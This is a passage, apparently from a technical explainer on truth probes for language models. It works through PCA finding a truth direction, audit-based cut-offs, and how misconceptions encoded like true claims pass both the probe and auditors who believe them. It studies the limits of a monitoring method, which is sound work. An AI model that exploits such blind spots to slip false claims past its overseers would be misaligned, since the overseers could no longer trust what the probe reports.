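The third step uses a weak classifier that labels 85% of true claims and 10% of false claims as true. It labels 225 claims false, although 135 of them are true. Adding 225 random claims from those it labels true gives a training pool of 450 that is 79% true. The variance due to truth is now 2.62, compared with 1.96 for the rival feature, so PCA finds the truth direction. This works only if the weak classifier's labels don't depend on the rival feature. A few labelled number comparisons show which end of the direction means "true", provided the sign carries over from that easier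 task. Accuracy is 82%, the same as in the second step, but the direction now ranks true claims above false ones almost perfectly, and the remaining errors come from the cut-off.

Suppose someone audits 100 random claims to decide where to set the probe's cut-off, and about ten of them are false. Combining those labels with the probe's verdicts gives an estimate of the share of true claims with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the estimate will usually fall between 85% and 95%. Cut-offs based on estimates of 85%, 90% and 95% all beat the 90% accuracy of calling everything true. But with an estimate of 85%, a third of the claims flagged as false are true, and with 95%, the probe misses half of the false claims.

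Suppose that 20 of the false claims are popular misconceptions, which the model represents exactly like true claims. If the auditors recognize them, their estimate is still right on average, and the pipeline still flags 100 claims. But the probe can't tell the 20 misconceptions from true claims, so it flags about 21 true claims and misses about 21 false ones. If the auditors believe the misconceptions too, they estimate that 92% of the pool is true. The pipeline then flags 80 claims, its accuracy measured against the auditors' labels is about 99%, and all 20 misconceptions almost certainly pass as true.
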